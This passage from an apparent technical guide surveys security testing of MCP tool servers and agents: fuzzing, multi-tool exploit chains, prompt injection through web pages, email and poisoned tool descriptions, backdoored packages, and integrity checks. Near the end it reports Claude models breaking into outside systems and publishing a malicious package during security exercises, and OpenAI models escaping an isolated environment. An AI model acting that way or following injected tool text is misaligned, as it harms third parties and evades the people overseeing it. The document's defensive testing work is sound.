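ToolFuzz looks for runtime errors by first fuzzing the tool alone. A model then turns each failing input into a natural-language request, and an agent carries it out to see whether the error recurs. Of 3,297 requests, 999 caused errors, which the researchers grouped into 41 distinct errors. Two simpler methods, in which a model wrote test requests directly, found 38 and 42 distinct errors but needed six to nine times as many requests.

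Wrong answers are harder to detect because the tool returns no error. ToolFuzz generates several requests with the same meaning, such as different ways of asking for a supermarket in one city. It flags a failure only if the agent sends different arguments, the tool returns different results and a model judges the answer implausible. It flagged 1,156 of 2,521 requests. Manual checks confirmed 622 of these as real failures, and the other 534 (46%) were false alarms. The simpler methods found only 26 real failures among 302 flagged requests.

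These figures measure reliability, not security, and the two can conflict. A map tool in the paper rejects any query of 100 characters or more, but its description doesn't mention the limit. ToolFuzz counts the rejection as a failure because the limit is undocumented, while a security test of input validation would count it as a pass.

### Faults that need several tools

An agent might search for a software patch, download it, save it and run it. Each step is reasonable for the task, but together they let a stranger's web page supply code that the agent executes. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *ChainFuzzer*, tested 20 popular open-source agent applications for such combinations, using GPT-5.1 as the agents' model:

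1. They searched the code of 998 tools and found 199 whose inputs could reach a risky function.
2. They worked backwards to find tools that could supply those inputs, either directly or through a saved file or database record. This gave 2,388 possible chains.
3. A model wrote and revised requests until an agent followed the chain five times in a row. This worked for 2,213 chains.
4. They inserted a test value into the user's request or into outside content, then checked its effect on the last tool.

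The test confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications, and 302 of the vulnerabilities (83%) needed more than one tool. It took 68 hours and about 121 million tokens of model text. The researchers checked 200 chains by hand and found every link correct in 183, but this check doesn't measure how many real chains the search missed.

Testing each tool separately might still expose many of the 302. The 365 vulnerabilities end in at most 199 tools, so some of those tools must appear in several chains. A direct test that treats every argument as hostile could find a flaw in the final tool without knowing the route to it. The chain adds evidence that outside content can reach the flaw. When the final tool is supposed to run code, it has no flaw of its own, so the chain is the only useful evidence.

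To confirm command injection, which accounts for 121 of the findings, Wu and colleagues required only that the test value reach the function that runs commands. For other types of fault, they looked for further evidence, such as a request to an internal address or a changed database query result. In 225 of the findings, the value came from the user, which is a serious problem on a shared service but less so on a computer the user already controls. In the other 140, it came from outside content.

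Wu and colleagues also measured how often the model's own safeguards hid a vulnerability. They tried to exploit each of 100 confirmed vulnerabilities five times. With the original test value, 91 of the 500 attempts succeeded, compared with 443 when they varied its form. The sample favours the second figure, because ChainFuzzer had already confirmed these vulnerabilities, partly by using such variations. But a tester who used only the original value would have seen more than 80% of attempts fail, even though every vulnerability was real.

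### Open-source fuzzers for MCP

Agent-Hellboy's *MCP Server Fuzzer* finds a server's tools automatically and has separate modes for fuzzing tool arguments and protocol messages. It begins with realistic inputs and then tries malformed and malicious ones. It generates many of these inputs with Hypothesis, a Python library for property-based testing. It can also confine file operations, stop the server from launching other applications and limit how long each test takes.

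In the published results, most tools received only five calls. Even if the inputs are independent, five calls without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. The guide still calls one server's file operations "solid" on this basis. More calls would help, but the tester would also have to add the rules that matter, such as the marker-file check for `read_report`.

MCPLint combines fuzzing with a security scanner and 56 rules for checking whether a server follows the protocol. By default, it fuzzes for five minutes with four parallel workers. It can save its inputs for later runs, limit memory and time, and produce reports for automated build systems. Its documentation describes the fuzzing as coverage-guided. A fuzzer needs instrumentation inside the server to measure code coverage, so a team should check what coverage MCPLint can measure on the team's server.

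### Containing a fuzz run

Four servers affected the test machine during Ananto and colleagues' experiments. One deleted files outside its workspace, one followed a path outside its permitted folder, one closed terminal sessions it didn't own, and one, DesktopCommanderMCP, started processes without limit. Agent-Hellboy had also tested DesktopCommanderMCP and attributed the errors in its process-starting tool to connection problems.

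A fuzz run therefore needs a disposable container or virtual machine and an account with no access to real data. Ananto and colleagues made the main file system read-only and gave each fuzzer a private temporary folder. The tester should also limit processes, memory and time. Every credential should be fake and unique to the run, so the tester can recognise it if it appears in an error message or a network request.

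The tester should block outside network access, but blocking can hide faults. Wu and colleagues note that a chain may fail to trigger a forbidden request because the environment stops it. A harmless local service that records requests solves this problem. Likewise, if the sandbox stops `read_report` from opening the marker file, the test should record the attempt as a tool failure. Agent-Hellboy's guide mentions contained path escapes, but its results tables show zero blocked operations for every tool, so a reader can't tell which tools attempted the escapes.

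Fake credentials can also stop a test before it reaches the tool's code. Ananto and colleagues called all 123 tools on a server for the Sitecore content-management system, but only one succeeded because the others failed at login. Across their 273 servers, the fuzzer executed only about 1,500 of 3,405 tools in each of three runs. Where possible, the tester should provide a local substitute for the outside service that accepts the fake login. The tester should also report how many tools completed at least one valid call, because the test has not checked input validation in a tool that rejects every call at login.

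## Security tests of public tool servers

Laboratory tests use servers that the tester installed, so they can't show how operators set up servers for other people. An operator may have switched off the login, left an old version running or exposed an internal tool to the internet by mistake. Some researchers have looked for such faults by testing live servers, while others have analysed the published code of thousands of servers without contacting them.

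### Corvus on 414 live servers

In July 2026, Padilla searched eleven public sources, including software registries, certificate records and internet-wide scans, for addresses that might belong to MCP servers. The last of four searches produced 4,110 candidates. Padilla counted a candidate as a server only if it correctly answered the message that opens an MCP session, and found 640 different servers over the four searches.

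Padilla tested 414 of them with Corvus, an open-source framework that Padilla also wrote. Its 13 static modules examine what a server publishes about itself, such as tool descriptions and schemas, and its 21 dynamic modules send requests and examine the replies. The other 226 servers rejected the test messages, gave unusable replies or went offline before they could be tested. Some may have rejected the messages because they were well protected, so the tested group could be less secure than public servers as a whole.

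Padilla filed 68 vulnerabilities as security advisories on GitHub. In one case, a document-search tool placed the caller's text directly in a database query. In another, a tool that fetched web pages accepted internal network addresses. A third server inserted the caller's text into the instructions for its own language model. Developers have fixed all three.

Corvus also flagged 52 servers (13%) for handling malformed protocol messages badly. Padilla describes this fault both as replying with internal details such as file paths and as accepting the malformed message without an error. Leaked details help an attacker, but accepting a malformed message may do no harm, so the 52 servers are probably not equally at risk.

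Corvus found that 380 of the 414 servers (92%) lacked OAuth, a standard way for a user to let one program use an account on another service without sharing the password. Padilla sometimes calls these servers unauthenticated, but a server without OAuth can still require a fixed token or key. Only one search counted servers whose tools anyone could call without a credential, and it found 106 out of 464 (23%).

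In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that 41% of 7,973 live servers required no authentication, 30% used OAuth and 29% used fixed tokens or keys. About 70% of servers therefore lacked OAuth, but that figure includes the 29% that still required a token or key.

### From a text match to confirmed execution

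Corvus gives each finding a score from 0 to 100 according to the kind of evidence behind it:

| Score | Evidence | What happens to the finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1–39 | Only a match with suspicious text | Corvus leaves it out of its standard report file |
| 40–70 | A moderate difference in response time | It goes into the report file |
| 71–84 | A large time difference or other strong change in behaviour | Padilla also reviews it by hand |
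| 85–100 | Direct confirmation that code ran | Padilla also reviews it by hand |

Manual review starts at a score of 70. For findings of critical or high severity, Padilla also wrote a separate demonstration and ran it against the live server before drafting an advisory. The score boundaries are rules of thumb, so a score of 80 doesn't mean an 80% chance that the fault is real.

These rules suit code faults better than poisoned descriptions. An injected instruction in a description is only text, so a text match may be the best evidence a scanner can get. Corvus would leave that match out of the report file, so an operator who relied on the file could miss the defects that a description audit looks for.

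Even evidence high on the scale can support less than it seems to. To test the tool that fetched web pages, Padilla gave it the address of a cloud provider's metadata service, which can hand out credentials. The call took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for an address that leads nowhere. Padilla concludes that the server could reach the service, but a long delay can also mean that the server tried to connect and got no answer. The timing suggests that the tool didn't block internal addresses, but it is weak evidence that an attacker could have obtained credentials. A tester could show more directly that the tool makes requests on a caller's behalf by giving it the address of a server the tester controls and recording the request when it arrives.

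Excluding missing OAuth, Corvus's category counts add up to 275, about four times the number of advisories (68). Some of the gap comes from false alarms, for example when a rate limiter or a content-delivery network changes a reply. The totals also differ because a server can appear in several categories, and one faulty package can run on many servers but need only one advisory. The ratio of 68 to 275 is therefore not the share of flags that were correct.

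Padilla also reports 687 tools that can run system commands. This count is based mainly on tool names, descriptions and schemas, which show what each tool is supposed to do. Some of these tools may run commands only inside a locked container, where they do little harm.

### Limits of the live scan

Working alone, Padilla wrote the Corvus scanner, ran it and judged its findings. Padilla acknowledges the risk of confirmation bias. Nobody has yet measured how often each module is right on a labelled set of servers. The number of missed faults is also unknown, because the manual review covered only what Corvus had flagged.

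The study excluded denial-of-service tests, which try to overload a server, because they could have interrupted other people's services. It covers only servers on the internet, not those that run on a user's own computer.

Of the 464 servers that answered on 21 July, 193 (42%) no longer answered three days later. Padilla attributes this mostly to temporary deployments, such as preview sites and developers' laptops. A missing server might have been repaired, moved or switched off, so its absence doesn't show that anyone fixed a fault. Servers with the most serious findings disappeared less often, with 9 of the 41 rated critical gone after three days.

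### Consent and harm

The owners of these servers hadn't agreed to the tests. Padilla argues that the servers were publicly reachable, that the tests used the fewest interactions needed and that the benefit came from reporting the flaws. But owners don't agree to a security test by leaving a server open, and some don't know that theirs is open. Zhou and colleagues found that a company's customer-management server exposed more than 5,000 records, including names and home or business addresses, because an internal service had no login. The company benefited from the warning, but the researchers had to use the server's tools to find out what it held.

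A tester who can't see the code also can't be sure that a request is harmless. Padilla tested the document-search tool by adding an always-true condition to its query, which made the server return more rows. Padilla says that nobody read or kept the documents, but the server had to send them because the larger reply was the evidence. In a tool that deletes records, the same condition could delete all of them. Corvus sends its injection tests to every tool that a server exposes, which could include one that reacts this way. Ananto and colleagues' fuzzing made one server delete files outside its workspace, which could be a serious loss on somebody else's machine.

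Zhou and colleagues set a clearer boundary. They tested logins with their own accounts, and when a full attack would have meant taking over someone else's account, they stopped after confirming the weakness. They tried the full attack only in a controlled environment. Padilla could probably have done more controlled testing too, since the advisories name software packages that a tester can install privately. Live tests are easier to justify for things a tester can't learn from a private copy, such as whether a public server requires a credential.

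Reporting a flaw can also create risks. Padilla gave developers at least 90 days before publishing details. Some fixed the flaw within a day, while others didn't reply for weeks or had abandoned the project. Where private reporting was unavailable, Padilla opened an issue in the project's repository, which anyone can read if the project is public.

### SCAN-MCP and its levels of assurance

Analysing code avoids most of these problems. *Agent Smith in Action* scanned 10,121 servers with a program called SCAN-MCP, which works on local copies of their code. It finds the code behind each tool and uses a language model to identify where untrusted input enters and which risky operations it might reach. For every ordered pair of tools on a server, the model also judges whether the output or side effect of one could affect the other. Fixed rules then discard implausible combinations and any that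 involve more than four tools.

The researchers distinguish three levels of assurance:

- **Candidate:** The suspected path through the code has passed the fixed rules.
- **Reported finding:** The model has also written a sketch of a test and stated its expected effect, such as the creation of a particular file.
- **Confirmed finding:** An analyst has run the test on an isolated virtual machine and seen that effect.

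Stating the effect in advance keeps the analyst from counting any odd behaviour as a success. Only a small part of the study reached the highest level. SCAN-MCP reported 27,123 findings, 8,422 of which involved several tools. The analysts tested 150 of them, from a random sample of 100 servers chosen to reflect the mix of marketplaces and programming languages.

On the same 100 servers, the researchers ran four other scanners and applied the same standard of confirmation:

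| Scanner | Faults in one tool: confirmed / reported | Faults in a sequence: confirmed / reported | Share of all reports confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN-MCP | 105 / 130 | 19 / 20 | 82.7% |
| The same language model alone | 58 / 118 | 6 / 8 | 50.8% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (A.I.G) | 70 / 191 | 0 / 0 | 36.6% |
| Semgrep | 27 / 141 | 0 / 0 | 19.1% |
| Cisco mcp-scanner | 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 0% |

Semgrep searches code for patterns set by rules. Many of its false alarms concerned dangerous functions that callers couldn't reach or could use only in limited ways. Cisco's mcp-scanner had a different task, checking whether each tool's code matched its description, so its score of zero is weak evidence of how well it does that. As configured for this test, the three lowest-ranked scanners examined tools separately and couldn't report a faulty sequence.

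The analysts counted 26 of SCAN-MCP's reports as unconfirmed, including some they couldn't test because they lacked a login or a storage service, so 26 is not a count of false alarms. The paper gives a 95% range of 77% to 89% for the share of reports confirmed, but the range should probably be wider because several reports often came from the same server.

SCAN-MCP also missed faults, even though a high share of its reports were confirmed. The language model on its own confirmed 44 single-tool faults that SCAN-MCP had missed, so the 100 servers had at least 149 such faults and SCAN-MCP found at most 70% of them. AI-Infra-Guard confirmed 43 that SCAN-MCP had missed, though some may be among those 44.

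SCAN-MCP's own filters caused some of the misses. Turning them off raised the number of reports from 150 to 519 and the number of confirmed faults from 124 to 168. The filters had removed 44 real faults along with 325 reports that the analysts couldn't confirm. A team checking one important server might accept the work of reviewing the extra reports, but a marketplace checking thousands of servers probably couldn't.

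### Faults that need a sequence of tools

Suppose the server that offers `read_report` also has a tool called `share_file`, which copies a file into the reports folder so that colleagues can find it. `share_file` never shows a file's contents, and `read_report` opens only files in the reports folder. Each tool follows its own rules, but an agent can get around the folder restriction by calling `share_file` on a private file and then calling `read_report` on the copy.

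When tested separately, `read_report` correctly refuses the private file and `share_file` returns only "done". The leak appears only when `share_file` copies the private file and `read_report` then opens the copy. The tester has to run both calls as one test, because resetting the server between them would delete the copy, and check both replies against a rule such as "no reply ever contains text from the private file".

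The 19 confirmed sequences in the SCAN-MCP study came from nine of the 100 servers. The analysts also tried the final tool of each sequence alone, with varied inputs but the same starting conditions and attacker privileges, and the harmful effect never occurred. ChainFuzzer had left open whether any of its faulty chains ended in a tool that was unsafe by itself.

The final tool alone was enough in none of the 19 cases, but by the formula for a clean run, the true rate could still be as high as 15%. If faults on the same server always behave alike, only nine cases are independent and the limit is 28%. The analysts also didn't test the earlier tools alone. In the example, a rule that `share_file` may copy only public files would prevent the problem, and testing that rule would take only one call. Sequence tests are most useful when nobody has thought to write such a rule.

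One confirmed sequence involved a widely used server for controlling a web browser. Its tools for opening pages, clicking and uploading files could together send a private local file to an attacker's website. The supplier at first considered the report outside the project's security scope, but about two weeks later it changed how the server handles upload paths.

The analysts confirmed 19 of the 20 sequence reports they tested, but none of the 20 came from servers with 50 or more tools. Those servers produced 31% of the sequence reports across all 10,121 servers, and the same confirmation rate can't be assumed for them.

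SCAN-MCP also leaves out sequences that cross from one server to another. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined these by looking for tools that can read outside content, access private data or send data out. Based on their descriptions, 5,666 of 12,230 tools appeared to have at least one of these abilities, and tests through an agent confirmed this for 1,062. Tools are often designed to do these things, so the 1,062 are possible parts of an attack rather than faulty tools.

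The researchers then combined popular tools into ten chains, nine of which used tools from more than one server. They attacked each chain ten times through a web page or email containing injected instructions. Private data leaked in 36 of the 100 attempts, and at least once in nine of the ten chains. The agent ran without asking for confirmation, so these rates don't apply to setups where a user must approve each call. In a separate test of one chain, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 never completed the attack in 75 attempts each, while other models often did.

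Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* reports that an injected instruction could lead to code execution if the user had installed both Anthropic's Git server and the filesystem server. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Bugs Found in Official Anthropic Git MCP Server*, Anthropic accepted the report in September 2025 and released fixes in December. The Git server also failed to check paths properly, which a direct test could have found. Code execution depended on which other servers were installed, so an operator has to test the combination of servers that its agents use.

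### Code analysis compared with live testing

Code analysis and live testing often produce different results about access control. In *MCP-in-SoS*, Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) scanned the code of 222 popular Python servers and found at least one weakness in 191. Of the 15,962 findings, 30% concerned missing authorisation and 15% missing authentication. They did not run the servers to confirm them. A gateway in front of the server may check credentials, and a server that runs only on the user's computer may not need a network login. A live call without a credential shows whether the installation as a whole rejects it.

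The code may contain a proper login check that the operator has disabled in the settings, and code analysis would detect the check but not the setting. SCAN-MCP's sandbox would also miss the operator's setting, because the analyst builds a new installation from the project's documentation. A confirmed finding in the sandbox shows that the published code can fail, but not that a particular operator is exposed.

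Live testing of access control also has limits. A tester without an account can't check whether a logged-in user can see another user's data. Zhou and colleagues found at least one login flaw in each of the 119 OAuth servers they tested. They had started with 2,428 servers and kept only those that let new clients register automatically, then excluded duplicates, failed connections and servers with strict company controls. The result therefore provides little evidence about more restricted servers.

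A code scanner may report a dangerous function that no exposed tool can call, which was a common reason for Semgrep's false alarms. A live test won't report that function, but it will also miss a reachable one if the fault appears only after login or with an unusual input. SCAN-MCP's coverage is also incomplete, because it left out the 10.7% of tools that it couldn't match to their code.

### Findings that an owner can turn into tests

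An owner has the code, the settings and permission to test, so it can combine both methods without the ethical problems. A finding is ready to become a regression test once it specifies an input and a result that a script can check. The public studies suggest several:

| Fault in public servers | Test on the owner's server | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can call a tool | From outside the company network, call a harmless tool with no credential, an empty one and an expired one | Refusal each time, while a valid credential works |
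| The login service sends access codes to any address | Register a test client with a return address that isn't on the approved list | Refusal |
| A malformed message exposes internal details | Send an unknown method and a wrong version number | A standard error code with no file paths or program details |
| A tool contacts internal addresses | Give it the address of a harmless local recording service | No request arrives |
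| Two permitted calls expose a private file | Call `share_file` on a marker file, then `read_report` on the copy, without a reset | No reply contains the marker text |

Testing return addresses deserves priority for any server that uses OAuth with automatic registration. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers and found that 114 accepted any return address. An attacker who tricks a user into approving a login could then take over the user's session.

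*MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) also covers mistakes that a crash or an error message wouldn't reveal, including parameters that accept any destination and rules that exist only in a tool's description. If an email tool's description limits it to company addresses, the owner can call the tool directly with an outside test address and check that the server refuses the call.

The credential test has to run against the deployed server, because a copy may have different settings. The other tests can run on a private copy whenever the code changes, followed by a few harmless checks after deployment. The owner can also use the copy for the overload tests that Padilla had to leave out. *Agent Smith in Action* suggests running SCAN-MCP on each update and having analysts confirm the most important reports. Each confirmed report includes the calls and the expected effect, so the owner can keep it as a test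 after fixing the fault.

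## Integrity checks before deployment and reported failures

A test result applies only to the version the tester examined. If the supplier rewrites the description of `read_report` the day after an audit, the model reads text that nobody audited. An integrity check compares the tool an agent is about to load with the version somebody approved.

Shen and colleagues list five ways a trusted tool can become harmful. Someone can replace the description, add a backdoor to the code, update a dependency to a malicious version, redirect the server's address, or make many small changes that add up to a large one. It is unclear how often this happens. Padilla notes that the paper formalising such attacks included no large-scale measurement.

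### Making and comparing a fingerprint

A hash function such as SHA-256 computes the fingerprint. Changing one character produces a completely different value, and nobody has a practical way to write a second text with the same one. The check has five steps:

1. Connect to the server with the account the agent will use, and request the tool list.
2. Put each definition into a standard form, so that trivial differences in layout disappear.
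3. Hash the result.
4. Have a reviewer read the definition, then store the fingerprint with the full text, the reviewer's name and the date.
5. Repeat the first three steps before deployment and at every connection. If a fingerprint differs, keep the tool away from the model and show a reviewer the old and new text.

In Python, the second and third steps take a few lines:

```python
import hashlib, json

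def fingerprint(tool):
    text = json.dumps(tool, sort_keys=True, separators=(",", ":"))
    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode("utf-8")).hexdigest()
```

Sorting the keys prevents a false alarm when a server returns the same fields in a different order. Lists are not sorted, so a server that swaps the two names under `required` would still cause a false alarm, even though the schema's meaning hasn't changed.

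The description should be hashed exactly as it arrived. A test project listed on Glama, a directory of MCP software, compares twenty pinning policies, some of which strip invisible characters and collapse spaces before hashing. Under such a policy, an attacker could add instructions in invisible characters without changing the hash.

The operator also has to decide which fields to include in the fingerprint. FastMCP, a framework for building MCP servers, offers a recipe for computing a fingerprint but no standard one, because some systems need to track only the input schema and others also descriptions or versions. For a security check, the safest choice is to fingerprint the whole definition as received, including fields the client doesn't recognise. In one test, the project on Glama adds a marking to a parameter of an approved tool. Nothing on the reviewer's screen changes, so a fingerprint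 of only the name and description would stay the same.

When a tool's fingerprint differs, the check can block the tool or refer the decision to a person. If the agent runs overnight, nobody is available to decide, so the check should block the tool.

### What a match proves

Operators can compare more than the definition, and each kind of evidence supports a different conclusion:

| Evidence | What a match proves | What can still be wrong |
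|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the definition | The model will read the approved text and schema | The code behind them |
| Fingerprint of the package | The installed files are the approved ones | Anything the code downloads or contacts later |
| Publisher's signature | The holder of the publisher's key signed these exact files | The publisher's honesty, or a stolen key |
| Build record | The package came from the stated source and build process, if the builder is trustworthy | Harmful code in that source |

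None of them proves that the approved version was safe.

Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, tested what a valid signature guarantees. They wrote five MCP servers, each with a clean first release, and then 52 releases containing hidden code. All 52 had valid signatures and still did their advertised jobs. When the only protection was a signature check with a pinned publisher key, private data leaked in 114 of 153 attack runs. The agent itself forwarded the data in six of those runs, and the tools caused the other 108 leaks. One update that changed only a dependency leaked data in all three of its runs.

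The result shows why pinning a publisher's key is weaker than pinning a version. A pinned key accepts every later release that the same publisher signs, whereas a fingerprint of the first package would have held back all the updates for review. The researchers wrote the attacks themselves, so the result doesn't measure how common malicious signed tools are.

That review could easily have failed. After the researchers disguised the hidden code, a static scan flagged only 1 of the 52 releases, and a trial of three calls with decoy data flagged 28. Aun and colleagues therefore propose limiting the damage instead. Their system runs each call in fresh copies of the tool and gives each copy only the data its destination may receive. They detected no leak in 153 runs, but these were 51 attack cases repeated three times each, so the upper limit on the leak rate is closer to 6% than 2% and applies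 only to attacks like theirs.

### Trust on first use and signed definitions

Trust on first use means comparing every later version of a tool with the first one accepted. The Trail of Bits wrapper from the first section works this way, but adds an initial review. According to Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025), it passes a new server's tool descriptions to the application only after the user has read and approved them. Later, it withholds any tool that is new or whose description or parameters have changed, and it blocks the whole server if the server's general instructions change.

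A tester can draw test cases from the documentation for Trail of Bits' *mcp-context-protector*. The wrapper compares instructions, tool descriptions and input schemas. Annotations aren't on that list, so a supplier might be able to relabel a tool that deletes files as read-only without triggering a review. The wrapper also accepts any configuration that matches an approved one. If old approvals stay in its database, a server could return to an earlier version with a known flaw. The database is a file in the user's home folder, so a local server with permission to write there could add its own approval.

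Trail of Bits warns that when servers update frequently, users who face many requests may stop reading them or remove the wrapper. It suggests that security engineers review these servers centrally.

Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose that publishers sign each tool definition and give every change a new version number. The client verifies the signature with the publisher's public key, then asks the user for approval again if the version is newer or the content has changed under the same number. Without the publisher's private key, a stranger could not pass off a copy as the publisher's own tool. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, describes a registry that would hold the public keys, the signed definitions and a log of changes. Suppliers and application developers would have to change how they work, whereas the wrapper works with existing servers.

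Bhatt and colleagues' outline for the client has a gap that testers should check. When a server offers an older version, the client logs a warning and leaves the decision to local policy. If the implementer forgets to add a policy, the client stores the older version as approved without asking anyone.

Changes to code are harder to detect. The paper's example of a rug pull is a wallpaper tool that keeps its name and version while new server-side code uploads the user's documents. The paper suggests including a fingerprint of the tool's interface in the signed definition. But the wallpaper tool's interface needn't change, so both the signature and the fingerprint would still match.

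### Testing the check on `read_report`

The tester approves the clean tool, makes one change at a time and tries to load the result:

| Change | Expected result | Mistake to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Change "first" to "last" in the description | The tool stays blocked until a reviewer approves it | The check treats new wording as a minor change |
| Raise the line limit from 500 to 5,000 | The tool stays blocked | The fingerprint covers only the name and description |
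| Add a tool named `share_file` | The new tool stays blocked and `read_report` still works | One fingerprint for the whole list blocks both |
| Reorder the fields without changing their meaning | The tool loads | The check hashes the text without sorting it |
| Change the code but not the description | A package fingerprint blocks a local server, but a remote server loads | The operator counts the remote case as protected |
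| Change a remote dependency | The fingerprints match and the tool loads | The operator has no test of the tool's behaviour |
| Publish a signed update after approval | The agent keeps the approved version until a reviewer accepts the update | The start command always fetches the newest version |
| Make the fingerprint store unavailable | No tool loads, and the operator receives an error | The check saves the current definition as its new baseline |

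Some scanners, such as aiguard, pin a single fingerprint of the whole tool list. This safely catches a supplier adding `share_file`, but the changed fingerprint can also stop an agent that needs only `read_report`.

A remote dependency is a service that the tool's code contacts while running, such as a document converter. An operator can lock the versions of downloaded libraries, but not the behaviour of a service on someone else's computer. A tester can replace the service with a local copy, alter the copy's replies and check whether the tool's regular tests detect the difference.

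To test how the check handles an unavailable fingerprint store, the tester should delete, lock and corrupt the file, and also restart the check with an altered tool. Waxell's *Rug Pull Detection for MCP Tools*, the documentation of a commercial monitor, describes fingerprints that are lost when the process restarts, so a tool definition that changed during the restart would become the baseline. mcpseal, an open-source tool, writes its fingerprints to a lock file that the team keeps in its code repository, so they survive a restart and the repository records who changed them.

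A fingerprint check gives the same result every time for the same definition, so repeating an alteration adds almost no information. The tester should vary the alterations instead. The definition of `read_report` contains ten values, and a script can change each of them in turn. The script should also add elements that the definition lacks, such as an annotation, an unknown field and a description for the `path` argument. Finally, it should load the unaltered tool with its fields in several orders to check for false alarms.

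### The time between the check and the call

A tool can change after it passes the check but before the agent calls it, or it can do harm before the check runs. A test that compares two saved files will never detect either failure, because both depend on when the check runs.

Waxell's monitor fetches and fingerprints the definitions at the first tool call of each session. By then a poisoned description may already have steered the model. Trail of Bits' wrapper checks earlier, as soon as it connects, and again whenever the server announces that its tools have changed, though a malicious server might not announce the change.

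A small test server can cover these cases by returning the clean definition of `read_report` to the first request and an altered one later. The tester should try the switch with and without an announcement, after a reconnection, and while the reviewer is still reading. In the last case, the check must store the text the reviewer read, not fetch the definition again when the reviewer clicks "approve". The tester should also record the text that reached the model, because the check may have compared a different copy.

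Comparing tool definitions is too late to stop malicious code in a local package, because a client has to start the server before it can request the tool list, and by then the package's code has run. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, describes a package that imitated the official MCP server for the PostgreSQL database. Its code ran during installation and sent out information about the computer. The operator therefore has to compare the package's fingerprint before installing it, and should do the first installation and launch in a container without real credentials.

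A start command that names a package but no version may fetch a new release each time the agent starts. The wrapper identifies a local server by its start command, so it would treat the server as the same one and accept new code if the definition was unchanged. No client-side check can rule out unnoticed code changes on a remote server, because the supplier can change the code between any two calls.

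### The postmark-mcp package

postmark-mcp was a real incident. The package let agents send email through the company Postmark, and its publisher distributed it on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript software. According to the security firm Koi, 15 versions worked normally before version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address controlled by the developer. Postmark's *Security Alert* confirms this account and adds that the company had nothing to do with the package and had not published its MCP server on npm. The developer had copied the code from Postmark's official repository.

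The number of victims is unknown. Koi guessed that 300 organisations were affected by assuming that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. The Hacker News (2025) reported 1,643 downloads in total and said that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September 2025. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) listed it as malicious on 26 September. If the 15 September upload was the first version, the "weekly" figure covers most of the package's life, and users had only days to come to trust it.

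Koi reports that nothing changed except the added line, so a fingerprint of the tool's definition would have missed the backdoor. A signature check that accepted any release signed by the same developer would also have missed it. But a check that the publisher was Postmark would have blocked every version, including the harmless ones.

A fingerprint of the package would have kept existing users on their approved version until somebody read the update, and a reviewer comparing the two versions would have had one new line to examine. The fingerprint would not have helped anyone who first installed version 1.0.16, because that version would have become their baseline. A behaviour test would have protected both groups. The tester connects the tool to a local substitute for the email service, sends a message to one recipient and checks that the recorded request lists no other recipient.

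An operator who installed only releases more than two weeks old would also have been protected here, because they would have seen the warning before installing the backdoored one. This policy depends on somebody else finding the backdoor in time, and it delays security fixes unless the operator makes an exception for them.

Removing the package from npm left it on the machines where people had installed it. An operator therefore needs a list of which agents use which fingerprint, so that withdrawing an approval also stops copies already running.

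### Microsoft's altered tool description

The invoice scenario from the first section, which Microsoft published in June 2026, is a constructed example with no named victim or measured results. Microsoft gives no details of the real attacks behind it. The scenario is evidence that the steps fit together in a plausible system, but not of how often they succeed.

In the scenario, the altered server keeps its tool name and user-facing summary, and only the description that the model reads changes. The new description contains an instruction, hidden among formatting advice, to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them to the next call as an extra parameter. The altered text takes effect at once in configurations where a new description doesn't require a new approval.

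A fingerprint that includes the description would catch this change, provided that the client compares it whenever it fetches the definition. Several other checks would not:

- A list of approved servers would still match, because the server is the same.
- A fingerprint of the name and summary would also match.
- The operator couldn't compare the package, because the supplier runs the server.
- An audit before the original approval would have examined the harmless description.

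A blocked update still needs careful review, because the injected text looks like legitimate guidance and a hurried reviewer might approve it. The team should run its description audit on the new version and highlight every added sentence. Microsoft recommends reviewing such changes as strictly as changes to an agent's system prompt.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

An integrity check can also cover the environment a test runs in. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security exercises. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In one incident, a model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

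According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither the company nor its testing partner knew about the open internet connection. The company found the first three incidents only by searching 141,006 earlier runs. That search missed some runs with internet access, and a later search found a fourth incident.

Fingerprinting the tools would not have helped, because no tool had changed. Fingerprinting the environment's settings would probably have failed too. If the settings were already wrong when somebody approved them, a matching fingerprint would show only that they had not changed since.

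In this case, the tester can check for outside access before the run with a script that tries to contact a recording server the tester controls. The script uses web requests, DNS lookups and any package registry the environment offers, and none of these attempts should reach the server. It has to run on every machine in the exercise, because the open connection was on machines that the model reached during the task. The tester should also run it once from a machine with permitted access to confirm that the recording server works.

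Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This is persuasive, because the models used a connection that was already open. But isolating the environments would have prevented the harm without correcting the models' behaviour, which the company judged reckless. A connection test before the run can also miss a way out. At OpenAI, models used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape an isolated environment that could have passed such a test.

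Anthropic now asks testing partners to verify isolation before every evaluation (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). It also asks them to have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, and to monitor the real runs as they happen.

### The release gate

A release gate is a set of tests that a change must pass before it reaches users. Gates built for ordinary software can miss changes that matter to agents. API Evangelist (2026) points out that rewriting a tool's description changes how agents behave, yet passes every check that covers only structure. MCPLint can compare fingerprints in a build pipeline, but it returns exit code 0 both when nothing has changed and when it grades a change as minor, so a gate that checks only the exit code may let a minor change through without review.

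The team doesn't have to repeat every test after every change:

| What changed | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| The agent's model | Tests of the complete agent with injected instructions, including whether suspicious calls raise an alert |
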